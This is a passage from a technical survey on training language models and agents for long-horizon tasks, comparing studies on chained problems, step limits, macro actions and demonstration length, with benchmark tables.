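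Qwen3-235B-Thinking, another strong model, came closer to its predicted accuracy on chains of five AIME 2024 problems. It scored 69.2%, and the baseline predicts 72% from its accuracy on single problems. On chains of AIME 2025 problems, it scored 29.2% against a prediction of 67%. Its accuracy on single problems was almost the same for both years, so their difficulty doesn't explain the contrast. The model might have done better on the 2024 chains because its training data included more solutions to that year's problems.

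In the models DeepSeek trained to imitate R1, the average position of errors settled at 4,000 to 6,000 tokens for the 7-billion-parameter version and 8,000 to 10,000 tokens for the 32-billion-parameter version, no matter how many problems followed. Models also spent too much of their thinking on the early problems and sometimes stopped before reaching the last one.

*R-HORIZON* then trained the 7-billion-parameter model on linked problems, rewarding only the last answer. The table shows how well this training generalized on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The last column gives the baseline prediction for eight problems.

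| Training | One problem | Eight linked problems | Baseline for eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 11.8% | 59% |
| Single problems | 95.6% | 8.4% | 70% |
| Pairs | 95.4% | 21.4% | 69% |
| Chains of four | 94.6% | 50.6% | 64% |

Training on chains of four problems closed most of the gap between the model and the baseline on chains of eight. Training on pairs helped much less, and training on single problems made the model slightly worse at long chains. Xu, Bai and colleagues found similar transfer from pairs to three-link problems. Their four models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, solved 69 to 80% of three-link problems after training on pairs, compared with 40 to 70% after ordinary training.

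Training on linked problems also helped with ordinary ones. The model in *R-HORIZON* scored 65.4% on AIME 2024 after training on pairs, 7.5 points higher than after training on single problems and 17.1 higher than before training. The gain over single-problem training was largest on this test. Pairs added 1.7 points on AIME 2025 and slightly lowered the scores on two easier tests, for an average gain of 1.8 points across the four. Training on chains of four, which worked best for long chains, gave a slightly lower average than training on single problems.

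### When training contains nothing long, or nothing short

In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on a crafting game, in which it combines ingredients into intermediate products until it has made a target item. When pretrained only on tasks of one to five steps, the model solved 93% of such tasks within eight attempts, but 0.8% of those with six to eight steps and none of the longer ones.

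Adding 5% of the available six-to-eight-step examples raised success on tasks of that length to 52%. Tasks of nine or more steps needed a larger share of their examples. After training on all the shorter data, the model solved 11% of these longest tasks with 5% of their examples and 79% with half. The individual figures are unstable, however. Adding the first 5% of the longest examples cut average success on six-to-eight-step tasks from 88% to 42%, and adding more restored it.

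These results concern imitation during pretraining, not reinforcement learning. They suggest that a developer can train mostly on short examples but can't always leave out long ones, and that the share of long examples needed may rise with task length.

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) instead trained each model on problems of one fixed length, with no shorter ones to start from. They used ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers. In each problem, several equally long paths lead out from a central point, and the model must name the first step of the path that leads to a given endpoint. It has to answer immediately, without written reasoning, so it must trace the whole path internally.

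GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned to plan up to five steps this way. Models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, because a model that always fails has no partial success to learn from. The best models trained on shorter paths could apply the method they had learned to paths of up to eight steps, although their accuracy fell as the paths got longer.

This ceiling applies to planning without written steps. When Xu, Jettkant and Ruis taught models to write out the path backwards, the models solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates. Reasoning models can normally write such steps, so the study provides little evidence about the longest task they can learn. Like the arithmetic chains, though, it supports starting with short problems.

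### What chained problems leave out

Skill at chained problems might be little more than keeping careful track of numbers, because each problem lists its subproblems in order and specifies where each number goes. Someone repairing software, by contrast, has to decide what the subproblems are, and may find out at the fortieth action that the third was a mistake.

Chains also have an unusually simple structure, since each step needs only the result of the one before. He, Li and colleagues tested a task in which separate lines of work branch off and later merge, so the model must retrieve results from much earlier. Accuracy fell steeply as these problems grew, even in the model trained on whole problems of this type. Park, Kaur and Arora found in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) that structure also matters in arithmetic puzzles. Models learned solutions that split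 the work evenly before they learned deep, lopsided ones, and some of the lopsided forms stayed unreliable.

The gains on AIME are the best evidence against the objection. Contest problems don't come divided into steps, so a model that had learned only to copy numbers from one question to the next should not have improved on them. But the gains were small on average, and a contest problem needs far less planning than a software project.

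Xu, Bai and colleagues checked whether the benefit came from linking the problems. Their 4-billion-parameter model averaged 28.1% across six tests after training on single problems and 30.3% after training on the same number of linked pairs. The average fell to 24.8% when they put two problems in one prompt without linking them, and was 28.0% when they linked the problems but supplied the first answer. The model benefited only when it had to find an intermediate result and then use it, which is a modest part of what long tasks require.

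There is also some evidence that training on linked problems helps models notice old mistakes. Before such training, the models in *R-HORIZON* mostly checked only the problem they were working on, and in more than half of the problems they never looked back at an earlier one. After training on linked problems, the model looked back more often. This habit is useful because an early error loses the whole reward. But the model has to find the error by rereading its own work, because nothing in a chain signals a wrong answer the way a failing test signals a faulty repair.

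## Agents trained on few actions and tested on many

Unlike a model answering a chain of linked problems, an agent sees the result of each action, so each step can change what it faces next. Longer agent tasks usually also involve harder decisions, so it is hard to tell whether an agent fails because of the length or the difficulty. Some researchers have therefore built tasks in which the rules stay the same and only the number of required actions grows.

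### The same puzzle with more moves

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, trained agents on tasks that call for the same kind of reasoning at every length. In their Sudoku task, the number of empty cells sets the number of moves. One simple rule is that a cell must hold a 9 if its row, column and box already contain the other eight digits. Rules like this can solve both a puzzle with 10 empty cells and one with 40, but the longer puzzle takes four times as many moves.

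Kim and colleagues also used Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles aside to free a trapped car, and WebShop, a simulated online store. *horizon length*, labindex's short note on the study, lists the main model as Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters. They checked their findings on a 4-billion-parameter model and on two closed models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash.

Extra steps alone made training unstable. According to WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a summary of the study, performance collapsed when the agents trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells, but not when they trained on shorter ones.

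### Why training collapses

Kim and colleagues attribute the instability to problems with exploration and credit assignment. Successful attempts become rare, and a single score has to cover every action. An agent that gets 90% of its moves right solves 35% of 10-move puzzles but only 4% of 30-move puzzles, so in most groups of eight attempts at the longer puzzles, every attempt fails and there is no training signal.

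Long episodes also magnify the damage from a bad update. If noise in training lowers the accuracy per move from 90% to 88%, success on 10-move puzzles falls from 35% to 28%, but success on 30-move puzzles falls by about half, from 4.2% to 2.2%. The agent then has fewer successes to learn from, which makes the next update noisier. This feedback may be why performance collapses instead of improving slowly.

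Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ESOpt*, explain how the noise grows. In simplified form, reinforcement learning estimates the best change to the model's parameters from one episode as

g = (R − b) × [∇log π(a₁|s₁) + ∇log π(a₂|s₂) + … + ∇log π(a_H|s_H)]

R is the outcome reward, and b is a reference value such as the group average. Each term in the brackets is the parameter change that would make one action, a, more likely in the situation, s, where the agent took it. The same score multiplies all H terms. If the terms are roughly uncorrelated and no single action has much influence on the result, the variance of the estimate grows in proportion to H. An estimate from 45-move episodes then has about nine times the variance of one from 5-move episodes, so it needs about nine times as many episodes to be equally precise.

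Zheng and colleagues tested this on Sudoku with 5, 10 or 15 empty cells, using a 4-billion-parameter model that could fill at most one cell per turn. They trained and tested a separate copy of the model at each length. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Training method | 5 cells | 10 cells | 15 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 | 31.3 | 10.4 |
| GRPO | 85.4 | 67.7 | 40.6 |
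| PPO | 90.6 | 56.3 | 0.0 |
| Evolution strategies | 89.6 | 62.5 | 53.1 |

PPO, or proximal policy optimization, uses a second model called a critic to estimate at each turn how well the episode is going. It was the best method on 5-cell puzzles, but with 15 cells and a reward only at the end, the critic never learned to make useful estimates. Evolution strategies add random changes to all the model's parameters, run the altered copies through whole episodes, and move the model towards the copies that scored well. Each episode tests one set of changes, so the estimate of which changes help contains no sum over actions. This method did best on the longest puzzles.

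GRPO still worked with 15 cells, but it took 19.0 hours on four processors, compared with 5.4 hours for 5 cells. Each training set contained only 32 puzzles, so the exact rates are less reliable than the overall pattern.

### Macro actions and subgoals

Kim and colleagues prevented the collapse by reducing the number of decisions in an episode. One way is to give the agent macro actions, which each bundle several elementary actions. If the agent can fill three Sudoku cells in one turn, a puzzle with 30 empty cells takes 10 decisions. WisPaper reports that agents did better when they could choose how many cells to fill than when the number was fixed, because a fixed bundle can overshoot.

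Another way is to divide the task into subgoals that a program can check, such as completing one 3 × 3 box. An agent that fills six boxes correctly and then makes a mistake still earns credit for the six. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* applies the same idea in a training method called *BEACON*, which divides episodes at milestones and rewards partial progress between them.

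According to labindex, when Kim and colleagues artificially lengthened the horizon again during training, the collapse eventually returned. This is good evidence that the number of decisions was itself a cause of the instability.

Bundling actions is harder when the agent needs to see their results. An agent playing Sudoku loses little by placing three digits before looking at the board again, but one searching a house for a mug has to look inside one cupboard before it knows whether to open the next. *Act More, Decide Less* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lets agents bundle actions in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory. Agents trained with ordinary GRPO either took one action at a time or committed to bundles that were too long, because an outcome reward doesn't show where a bundle should end.

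Yang and colleagues took that information from successful episodes. They had the model divide each episode into phases and write each phase as a small program, with each phase's end marking the end of a bundle. In some training attempts, the agent could call these programs, and the software converted the calls into bundles of ordinary actions for it to learn from. After training, the agent used bundles without access to the programs. Its success rate was 7.0 to 31.3% above that of the strongest alternative in each setting, and it made up to 78.9% fewer decisions.

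Models may also learn to bundle steps together by themselves. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracked shortcuts that combine several rewriting steps into one. The model kept discovering new shortcuts throughout reinforcement learning, and by the end it mostly used ones it had found earlier in training.

### The same difficulty in robot control

Long horizons limit learning outside language models too. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, trained simulated robots with offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed record of past behavior instead of new attempts. The four tasks included arranging cubes and steering a humanoid robot through a giant maze. Each task had up to a billion recorded steps, 1,000 times as many as usual.

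None of the four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all of them failed completely on the hardest cube task. Success rates often leveled off well below 100% as the data increased. Networks up to 35 times as large helped on some tasks but did not solve the problem.

Park and colleagues attribute much of this to the fact that many such methods estimate how good a situation is partly from their own estimate for the next one. An error near the goal therefore passes back step by step, and further errors add to it on the way.

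They demonstrated this with a simulated combination lock with 256 to 4,096 positions in a row. At each position, one of two actions moved the agent forward and the other sent it back to the start. As the lock grew longer, a method that learned from estimates one step ahead got worse faster than one that looked 64 steps ahead. On the longest lock, looking 64 steps ahead reduced the chain of estimates from 4,096 links to 64. Enlarging the network or changing the learning rate had little effect.

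On the robot tasks, looking several steps ahead helped, and so did splitting the agent into one part that chose subgoals and another that reached them. SHARSA, which does both, was the only method to achieve meaningful success on all four tasks, although it did not master them all.

GRPO doesn't learn from its own estimates of future success, so this build-up of errors doesn't affect it directly. PPO's critic is closer to the methods Park and colleagues studied. Despite these differences, fewer decisions and nearer goals helped both the robots and the language agents.

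### Two explanations for transfer

Once training was stable, Kim and colleagues' agents could often handle longer tasks than those they had trained on. WisPaper reports that a model trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could still solve puzzles with 45. One explanation is that stable training makes each move more accurate, and the greater accuracy carries over to longer puzzles. Another is that macro actions leave fewer decisions to get wrong. The p^n baseline shows how each would affect a puzzle with 45 empty cells:

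| Accuracy per decision | One cell per decision | Three cells per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 40% | 74% |
| 99% | 64% | 86% |

The last column assumes that a decision about three cells is as reliable as a decision about one. If each cell has a separate 2% risk of error, a three-cell decision is right only 94% of the time, and success on the whole puzzle stays at 40%. Bundling therefore helps an agent after training only if some of the risk comes from taking a turn, such as the risk of misreading the board or writing a command in the wrong format.

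WisPaper identifies accuracy per step as the main reason for the transfer. Making a model trained with macro actions fill one cell at a time on the long puzzles would test this, because any remaining advantage would have to come from accuracy. The reason for the transfer matters in practice because an accurate agent keeps its advantage on tasks where it can't safely bundle actions.

Going from 30 cells to 45 is also a modest increase. If accuracy per move stays constant, an agent that solves 90% of 30-cell puzzles should solve 85% of 45-cell ones. Success at 45 cells shows that the skill doesn't break down just beyond the training length, but it is weak evidence of how the agent would perform on tasks ten times as long.

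The results of Zheng and colleagues allow a rough estimate of whether short training could replace long training. Their GRPO model solved 85.4% of 5-cell puzzles. If its accuracy per move stayed the same, it would solve 62% of 15-cell puzzles (0.854³), well above the 40.6% solved by the model trained at that length. This estimate is probably too high, because the untrained model's success rate fell much faster than it would have with constant accuracy per move. The untrained model solved 63.5% of 5-cell puzzles, so at constant accuracy it would have solved 26% of 15-cell ones, but it solved only 10.4%. If the trained model fell short by the same proportion, it would solve about 25%, and training at the full length would be better.

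WisPaper reports that agents that transferred to longer puzzles still struggled when a puzzle required a solving technique absent from training. One such technique is the X-Wing, which rules out digits by comparing two rows and two columns.

In realistic tasks, length and content usually change together. In *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model trained on basic command-line tasks performed about as well as a 235-billion-parameter model on longer ones. The longer tasks also had more complex files and folders, so the result is encouraging but doesn't isolate the effect of length.

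### A model that learned four steps but not eight

*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (Nie, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker transfer. Its agents process tables through a chain of 4, 8 or 16 operations, such as sorting rows or selecting columns. At each step, the agent sees every table produced so far and two recipes, one for the correct next operation and one for a different operation in the same task. It chooses a recipe and writes the command, which the software runs or rejects. The agent may issue up to twice as many commands as the task requires.

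Nie and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to imitate correct actions in 200 four-step workflows, then tested it on 20 workflows of each length. They also trained separate copies on longer workflows, with the same total number of example actions.

| Training | Tables shown in the test | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | all | 2/20 | 0/20 | 0/20 |
| Four-step workflows | all | 20/20 | 5/20 | 0/20 |
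| Four-step workflows | only those needed next | – | 20/20 | 18/20 |
| Workflows of the test length | all | 20/20 | 20/20 | 17/20 |

The last row shows that a model of this size can learn the long workflows, but the four-step model did not transfer to them when it saw all the tables.

Nie and colleagues also measured the agent's accuracy at individual steps, each time starting from a state in which all earlier steps were correct. In eight-step workflows, it chose the right action 68.8% of the time after step four. If the first four steps are almost certain to succeed, the baseline predicts that the agent will complete 0.688^4, or about 22%, of the workflows, which is about 4.5 out of 20. It completed 5. In sixteen-step workflows, its accuracy after step four was 50.4%, about what it would achieve by guessing between the two recipes. The baseline predicts almost no completed workflows in this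 case (0.504^12 is about 0.0003), and the agent completed none.

Compounding explains why accuracies of 69% and 50% lead to so few completed workflows, but not why accuracy fell so far from its near-perfect level on four-step workflows. That drop is a failure of transfer. The model's earlier mistakes can't have caused it, since every measurement started from a correct state.

The close match at eight steps is also a little misleading, because the baseline allows no retries and the agent had eight spare commands. If each retry had independently had a 68.8% chance of success, the agent would have completed more than 99% of the workflows. The agent must usually have repeated the same wrong choice after the software rejected it. Larger models can be better at recovering. An untrained 27-billion-parameter model had at least one command rejected in every sixteen-step workflow but completed 16 of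 the 20.

### How much depends on what the agent sees

Nie and colleagues kept the same four-step model and changed only the display. Their compact view lists the names of all the tables but shows the contents of only those needed for the correct next operation. Accuracy after step four rose to 100% in the eight-step workflows and 98.3% in the sixteen-step ones.

The model could therefore carry out the later operations. A likely cause of its failure is that the full view had become unfamiliar. Each operation adds a table, so from step five onwards the model sees more tables than it saw in training. The compact view, by contrast, looks much the same at step 15 as at step 3.

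But the compact view also gives the agent help that no deployed system could, because the software looks up the correct next action to decide which tables to show. If the wrong recipe uses a table whose contents are hidden, the agent can reject that recipe without understanding the task. The result of 18 out of 20 is therefore evidence about why the model failed, but it doesn't measure what the model could achieve by itself.

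Nie and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the hint from that of the compact view. When they named the relevant tables but still showed all the others, the four-step model completed 7 of 20 sixteen-step workflows, up from none. With both the hint and the compact view, it completed 19. The hint accounts for part of the benefit, but hiding the other contents also helped.

Prompt length alone doesn't seem to be the problem. Adding eight irrelevant tables to eight-step workflows more than quadrupled the prompt's length, but the agent still completed 7 of 20 workflows, down from 8. Showing only the two newest tables, a rule that doesn't depend on the correct answer, raised per-step accuracy on sixteen-step workflows from 72% to 92%. Even so, the agent completed only 4 of 20, close to the 5 that the baseline predicts.

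Changing the display can cause failure even when the length stays the same. Nie and colleagues trained copies of the model on sixteen-step workflows in the compact view and tested them on new workflows of that length. In each of three training runs, the model completed 50 of 50 in the compact view and none of 50 with all the tables visible. A larger model, with 8 billion parameters, completed 49 in the compact view and none with all the tables visible when trained in the compact view. When trained with all the tables visible, it completed all 50 in either view.

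A further experiment removed the hint from the compact view. Both recipes used the same table, so showing that table no longer revealed which recipe was right, and the agent had to read the table to choose. Models trained with the compact view chose correctly in all 50 pairs of test cases when tested with that view, but in only 9 pairs when everything was visible. Models trained with everything visible scored close to chance on this task.

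### When short practice covers a long task

Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give a theory that helps reconcile these results. They call a goal-reaching agent planning invariant if it chooses the same action whether it is heading for the final goal or for a waypoint on the best route there. If such an agent acts optimally from every starting state for every goal within some distance, it also acts optimally for goals twice as far away, because it acts as though it were heading for the midpoint, which is within that distance. Repeating the argument extends this to four times the distance, then eight, and so on.

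The proof depends on the agent having mastered short journeys from every state, including those that occur only in the middle of long journeys. Sudoku nearly meets this condition. The board always has 81 cells, and each correct move leaves one fewer cell to fill. An agent that starts with 45 empty cells has 30 left after 15 correct moves, and from then on the puzzle is within its training range.

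The opposite happens in the table workflows. The agent starts in a familiar situation, but tables accumulate and its situation never becomes familiar again. This difference could explain much of the contrast between the two studies. Many practical tasks are like the table workflows because files, messages and earlier results accumulate as the agent works. Compaction can keep the working history short, but the system has to decide what is relevant without knowing the correct next action.

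The training methods also differ. Nie and colleagues' workflow model learned only by imitating correct actions, so it had no practice in recovering from a rejected command. A reinforcement learning agent makes its own mistakes and can earn a reward by correcting them. The lack of practice might explain why the model repeated its errors, but not why it chose badly from states without errors. Kim and colleagues' agents also made fewer decisions when they used macro actions. Their tests were only 1.5 times as long as the longest training puzzles, while the workflow tests were two and four times as long as the training workflows.

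Myers and colleagues measure imperfect transfer with η, the factor by which success changes each time the distance doubles. With all tables visible, the four-step workflow model had an η of 0.25 from four to eight steps and zero from eight to sixteen. In the compact view, η was 0.9 from eight to sixteen. If η is high for one doubling, it may not stay high for the next. Under the p^n baseline, each doubling squares the success rate, so an agent that starts at 90% falls to 81%, then 66%, then 43%.

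The controlled tests of transfer mainly used models with 1.7 billion parameters. The longest tasks in these tests took 45 moves in Sudoku and 16 operations in the workflows, compared with thousands of steps for the software projects in *SWE-Marathon*.

In ScienceWorld, Nie and colleagues used a 27-billion-parameter model and somewhat longer tasks. After training to imitate solutions of at most 24 actions, the model completed 26 of 30 runs on tasks of that length, 15 of 30 on tasks of 25 to 40 actions, and 5 of 30 on tasks of 41 to 100. The long tasks were often of a different kind, so length may not be the only reason for the decline.

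After training that included longer solutions, the model chose the same action as the reference solution 82% of the time, compared with 70% after training on short solutions alone. But it completed only 27 of the 90 runs, compared with 46. Agreement with a reference solution is an imperfect measure of accuracy, because an agent can reach the goal by another route or recover from a wrong action. The result shows that adding long examples doesn't always improve performance on a mixture of short and long tasks. It doesn't show that long examples are harmful, because the two training sets also differed in the variety of their tasks.

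## How long agent training episodes need to be

The table-processing agents that trained only on four-step workflows failed on most longer ones, and the Sudoku agents transferred only to puzzles 1.5 times as long as those in training. Developers of practical agents therefore usually include some long episodes in training. As with token budgets, they can start with a low limit on the number of actions and raise it in stages. They then have to decide how high to raise the limit and how much of the training needs the highest setting.

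### What low and high limits teach a web agent

Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, trained Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to use websites. At each step the agent saw the current page and could click, type, scroll, go back, run a web search, or stop and answer. Most tasks in their first experiments took about six steps. In training, the agent attempted tasks, the software discarded the failed attempts, and the model learned to imitate the successful ones.

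In one experiment, agents trained with limits of 5, 10 and 20 steps were all allowed 30 steps in the test. The agent with the 5-step limit improved quickly and then got worse. It often stopped too early, even though it had many more steps available than in training. With a 5-step limit, only quick attempts can succeed, so the agent never sees a successful attempt that involved going back and looking elsewhere.

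The agent with the 20-step limit learned slowly. Training reinforced every step of a successful attempt, including useless clicks, so the agent learned to go back and try random links. It recovered only after several rounds of training. The longer limit helped on a content management system, where the agent had to explore, but made little difference on a discussion forum.

Shen and colleagues then raised the limit from 10 steps towards 30. One schedule added one step per round of training, and the other added ten. After ten rounds, the slower schedule reached 29.5% success and the faster one 32.25%, a difference of about two of the 62 test tasks. The slower schedule had only reached 20 steps by then, so the two agents also differed in the longest episodes they had trained on.

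Larger runs, with 128,000 training tasks for one benchmark and 11,000 for the other, gave clearer results (in percent):

| Step limit in training | WebVoyager (427 tasks on real websites) | WebArena (812 tasks on simulated websites) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.8 | 18.3 |
| 10 throughout | 59.1 | 23.8 |
| 30 throughout | 45.2 | 19.0 |
| Raised from 10 to 30 | 64.8 | 26.1 |

An agent trained with a 30-step limit from the start did worse on WebVoyager than the untrained model, while an agent whose limit was raised gradually to 30 did best. The second agent's attempts became shorter at first, then longer as the limit rose. In one task, it had to find an apple pie recipe with good ratings and many reviews. Early in training, it kept returning to the first recipe it had found, and it learned to go back to the list and try others only after the limit rose.

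Which agent did better depended on the website. On a recipe site, the agent with the rising limit succeeded 57% of the time, against 26% for the one trained at 10 steps. On Amazon, the agent trained at 10 steps did better, with 74% against 48%, and the gap on GitHub was similar. Learning to explore can make an agent less successful on tasks with a direct route. Shen and colleagues found that the agent with the rising limit sometimes left a site to search the web when the site's own filters would have been enough.

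### Raising the limit under ordinary reinforcement learning

Learning only from successes may make long episodes look worse than they are, because nothing discourages the wasted steps in a failed attempt. However, *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found similar trouble with long episodes using GRPO, which also learns from failures. On an information-search task, a model limited to 10 turns earned more reward at first than one limited to 5, but its performance soon collapsed. The 5-turn model trained stably and then stopped improving.

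Their remedy, ScalingInter-RL, starts with few turns and raises the limit at preset points in training. On the search task it overtook both fixed limits. Xi and colleagues also compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in five environments, using a model with 7 billion parameters (scores in percent):

| Environment | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | ScalingInter-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
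| WebArena | 9.8 | 22.0 | 26.0 |
| Search questions | 18.8 | 34.0 | 38.3 |
| TextCraft (a crafting game) | 42.0 | 89.0 | 91.0 |
| BabyAI (moving through a grid world) | 66.7 | 92.2 | 96.7 |
| SciWorld (simulated experiments) | 1.5 | 50.5 | 57.0 |

The schedule added about 4 points on average. This gain was consistent but small compared with the effect of reinforcement learning itself, which raised the SciWorld score by 49 points without any schedule.

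Other agents have trained with far more than 10 turns, so the collapse at 10 is not a general limit. *Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching the web and examining images. It allowed 25 turns with tools for the first 5 training steps, 50 for the next 10 and 75 for the last 10. A separate run that allowed 75 turns from the start did no better early on than one that allowed 25, and its score then fell.

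Tai and colleagues take this as support for raising the limit gradually, but the 75-turn run also kept learning from a stronger teacher model, whereas the main run dropped the teacher after 5 steps. A run with only 25 turns that kept the teacher for 10 steps also lost accuracy, so the teacher may have caused some or all of the decline.

Their measurements are more useful for estimating training time. The agent made an average of 14 tool calls per attempt in the first 5 steps and 22 in the last 5, far below the 75 allowed. Generating each training step's batch of attempts took 14.8 minutes under the 25-turn limit and 25.3 minutes after that. Tripling the limit therefore doesn't triple the generation time, because most attempts end well before they reach it.

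### Where extra turns stop helping

Both schedules leave the final limit to the developer. *Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) trained separate models with fixed limits between 10 and 80 turns to find out where a higher limit stops being useful. It used two benchmarks, AppWorld and BFCL. In AppWorld, an agent completes errands across simulated shopping, payment and email apps. BFCL tests whether a model can call the right software functions over several turns.

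On AppWorld, a 7-billion-parameter model scored about 17% when trained with a limit of 10 turns and about 60% with a limit of 30. Limits from 30 to 60 turns all led to about the same score. On BFCL, scores were about the same for limits from 20 to 50 turns. The low AppWorld score at 10 turns is unsurprising, because almost no attempt could earn a reward within that limit. The shortest successful attempt in a sample from training took 9 turns.

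These plateaus are for the best of eight attempts at each task. Average success is more sensitive to the turn limit. On BFCL, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 66.9% after training with a limit of 15 turns but 60.4% with a limit of 50, where its training was also unstable.

Zhang and colleagues then designed a rule that adjusts the limit during training. It looks at the last 100 successful attempts and finds the 90th percentile of their lengths, P90, which is the number of turns within which 90% of them finished. The limit K then moves a tenth of the way towards a target 10 turns above that:

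new K = 0.9 × K + 0.1 × (P90 + 10)

Halfway through training on AppWorld, P90 was about 37. A limit of 30 would then rise to 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 47 = 31.7. Unlike in the other two schedules, the limit can fall again if later successes become shorter. It settled at a moderate level whether it began at 10 or 50. In the main AppWorld setting, it ended at about 28, close to the lower edge of the plateau.

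The 10 spare turns are needed to keep the limit from repeatedly shrinking. A limit set exactly at P90 cuts off the longest successful attempts, which lowers P90 and then lowers the limit again. Without the spare turns, the limit shrank to about 7 turns and success fell to 15%.

The table compares average success in percent. The two rising schedules are Zhang and colleagues' versions of the ones described above.

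| Turn limit in training | AppWorld, 7B model | AppWorld, 14B model | BFCL, 7B model | BFCL, 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 throughout | 21.5 | 56.6 | 66.9 | 68.8 |
| 50 throughout | 31.1 | 65.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| 15, 20, 30, then 50 (after Shen and colleagues) | 37.3 | 60.1 | 55.8 | 70.5 |
| 10 to 50 in small steps (after Xi and colleagues) | 36.2 | 67.5 | 69.1 | 70.2 |
| Elastic Horizon | 39.5 | 77.9 | 71.6 | 73.6 |

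The adaptive rule scored highest in every column, but some of its leads are small. Across three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model, standard deviations were about 2 to 4.5 points, so the 2.2-point lead on AppWorld could be due to chance. The larger model had only one run per method.

The result also varies with the number of spare turns in a way that is hard to explain. Success on AppWorld was 12% with 5 spare turns, 39% with 10, 26% with 15 and 33% with 20. Zhang and colleagues don't claim a trend. Either the rule needs careful tuning or single runs vary more than the three repetitions suggest.

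With the 14-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, the adaptive run saved the most in the middle of training, when it used 25% fewer tokens per training step than the run fixed at 50 turns. By the end it used 11% fewer than the alternative that used the most. With the smaller model, the adaptive run needed 28% fewer tokens in total to reach 50% success. But the adaptive run and the run fixed at 50 turns peaked at almost the same success rate, 56.9% after 85 million tokens and 56.5% after 91 million. Stopping at the right limit gets an agent to a decent level sooner, but here it barely reduced the number of tokens needed for the best result.

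### How much of a demonstration to learn from

Imitation shows the effect of episode length more clearly, because the model learns from a fixed record and doesn't depend on its own rare successes. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained four copies of an 8-billion-parameter model to work in a terminal by imitating the same 59,400 or so demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model. One copy was trained on the first 4K tokens of each demonstration, and the others on the first 8K, 12K and 16K. Each copy then made eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench.

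| Tokens kept | Training time (hours) | Tasks solved at least once | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 10.2 | 24 | 78 |
| 8K | 21.7 | 25 | 97 |
| 12K | 35.4 | 29 | 111 |
| 16K | 50.8 | 26 | 110 |

Increasing the training length from 4K to 8K tokens added only one solved task but raised the number of successful attempts by almost a quarter, so the model mainly became more reliable. Going from 12K to 16K took 43% more time and brought no overall gain. About two thirds of the demonstrations were longer than 8K tokens, so the 8K model did fairly well even though its training data left out the ends of most of them.

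The 4K model showed what Dang and colleagues call under-persistence. It had learned from the first steps of each demonstration and had seen little of how the teacher dealt with failure. In a web data collection task, it never recovered once a bug appeared. In some attempts it accepted the faulty output, and in others it edited the final report but left the corrupted data file unchanged. Another task required repairing an old Fortran program whose build has to fail before the agent can fix it. The 4K model succeeded in 2 of 8 attempts and the 16K model in 7.

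The opposite problem is persisting too long. On the web page task, the 8K model succeeded every time, but the 16K model succeeded only 5 times out of 8. The 16K model often had a working script, noticed a small formatting flaw, and kept making corrections until it broke something. On a task in the text editor Vim, the 8K model succeeded 5 times and averaged 13 rounds of commands per attempt, while the 16K model succeeded 3 times and averaged 23.

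Although the total number of successes barely changed between 12K and 16K, eleven tasks improved and thirteen got worse, for 18 successes gained and 19 lost. Many of these changes are within the noise expected from eight attempts. Dang and colleagues repeated the evaluation four times, but always on the same trained models, so the drop from 29 solved tasks to 26 may be partly due to chance in training. The models' performance also leveled off after 12K on two other sets of tasks, so the pattern isn't limited to one benchmark.

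Dang and colleagues explain the leveling off with a bound on the model's error in imitating complete demonstrations. If the model learns from the first H decisions of N demonstrations, then, in slightly simplified form and with probability at least 1 − δ,

excess error ≤ B(H) + c × √[(C(H) + log(2/δ)) / N]

B(H) is the error that can come from never seeing what happens after decision H, and it is assumed to shrink as H grows. C(H) measures how many different behaviors the model has to tell apart. It grows with H because demonstrations that begin alike can branch into very different situations. The constant c depends partly on how strongly errors in the early part carry over to the rest. At some length, the second term can start to grow faster than the first shrinks. More demonstrations shrink the second term, so the best length may increase with the amount of data. This is an upper bound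 on imitation error, so it can't prove that task success peaks at 12K, and it doesn't explain over-persistence.

### Learning from half of the long demonstrations

Dang and colleagues next tested whether training required every long demonstration. They continued training the 8K model at 16K on a portion of the demonstrations longer than 8K tokens. They ranked these demonstrations by how well the 8K model predicted the part past 8K, then tried the most predictable ones, the least predictable ones, and random portions. Training times marked "about" are estimated from the number of demonstrations, and the rest are measured.

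| Training | Successful attempts | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 8K only | 97 | 21.7 |
| 16K throughout | 110 | 50.8 |
| 8K, then a random quarter at 16K | 111 | about 30 |
| 8K, then the most predictable half at 16K | 122 | 39.1 |
| 8K, then a random half at 16K | 121 | about 39 |
| 8K, then the least predictable half at 16K | 120 | about 39 |
| 8K, then all of them at 16K | 123 | about 57 |

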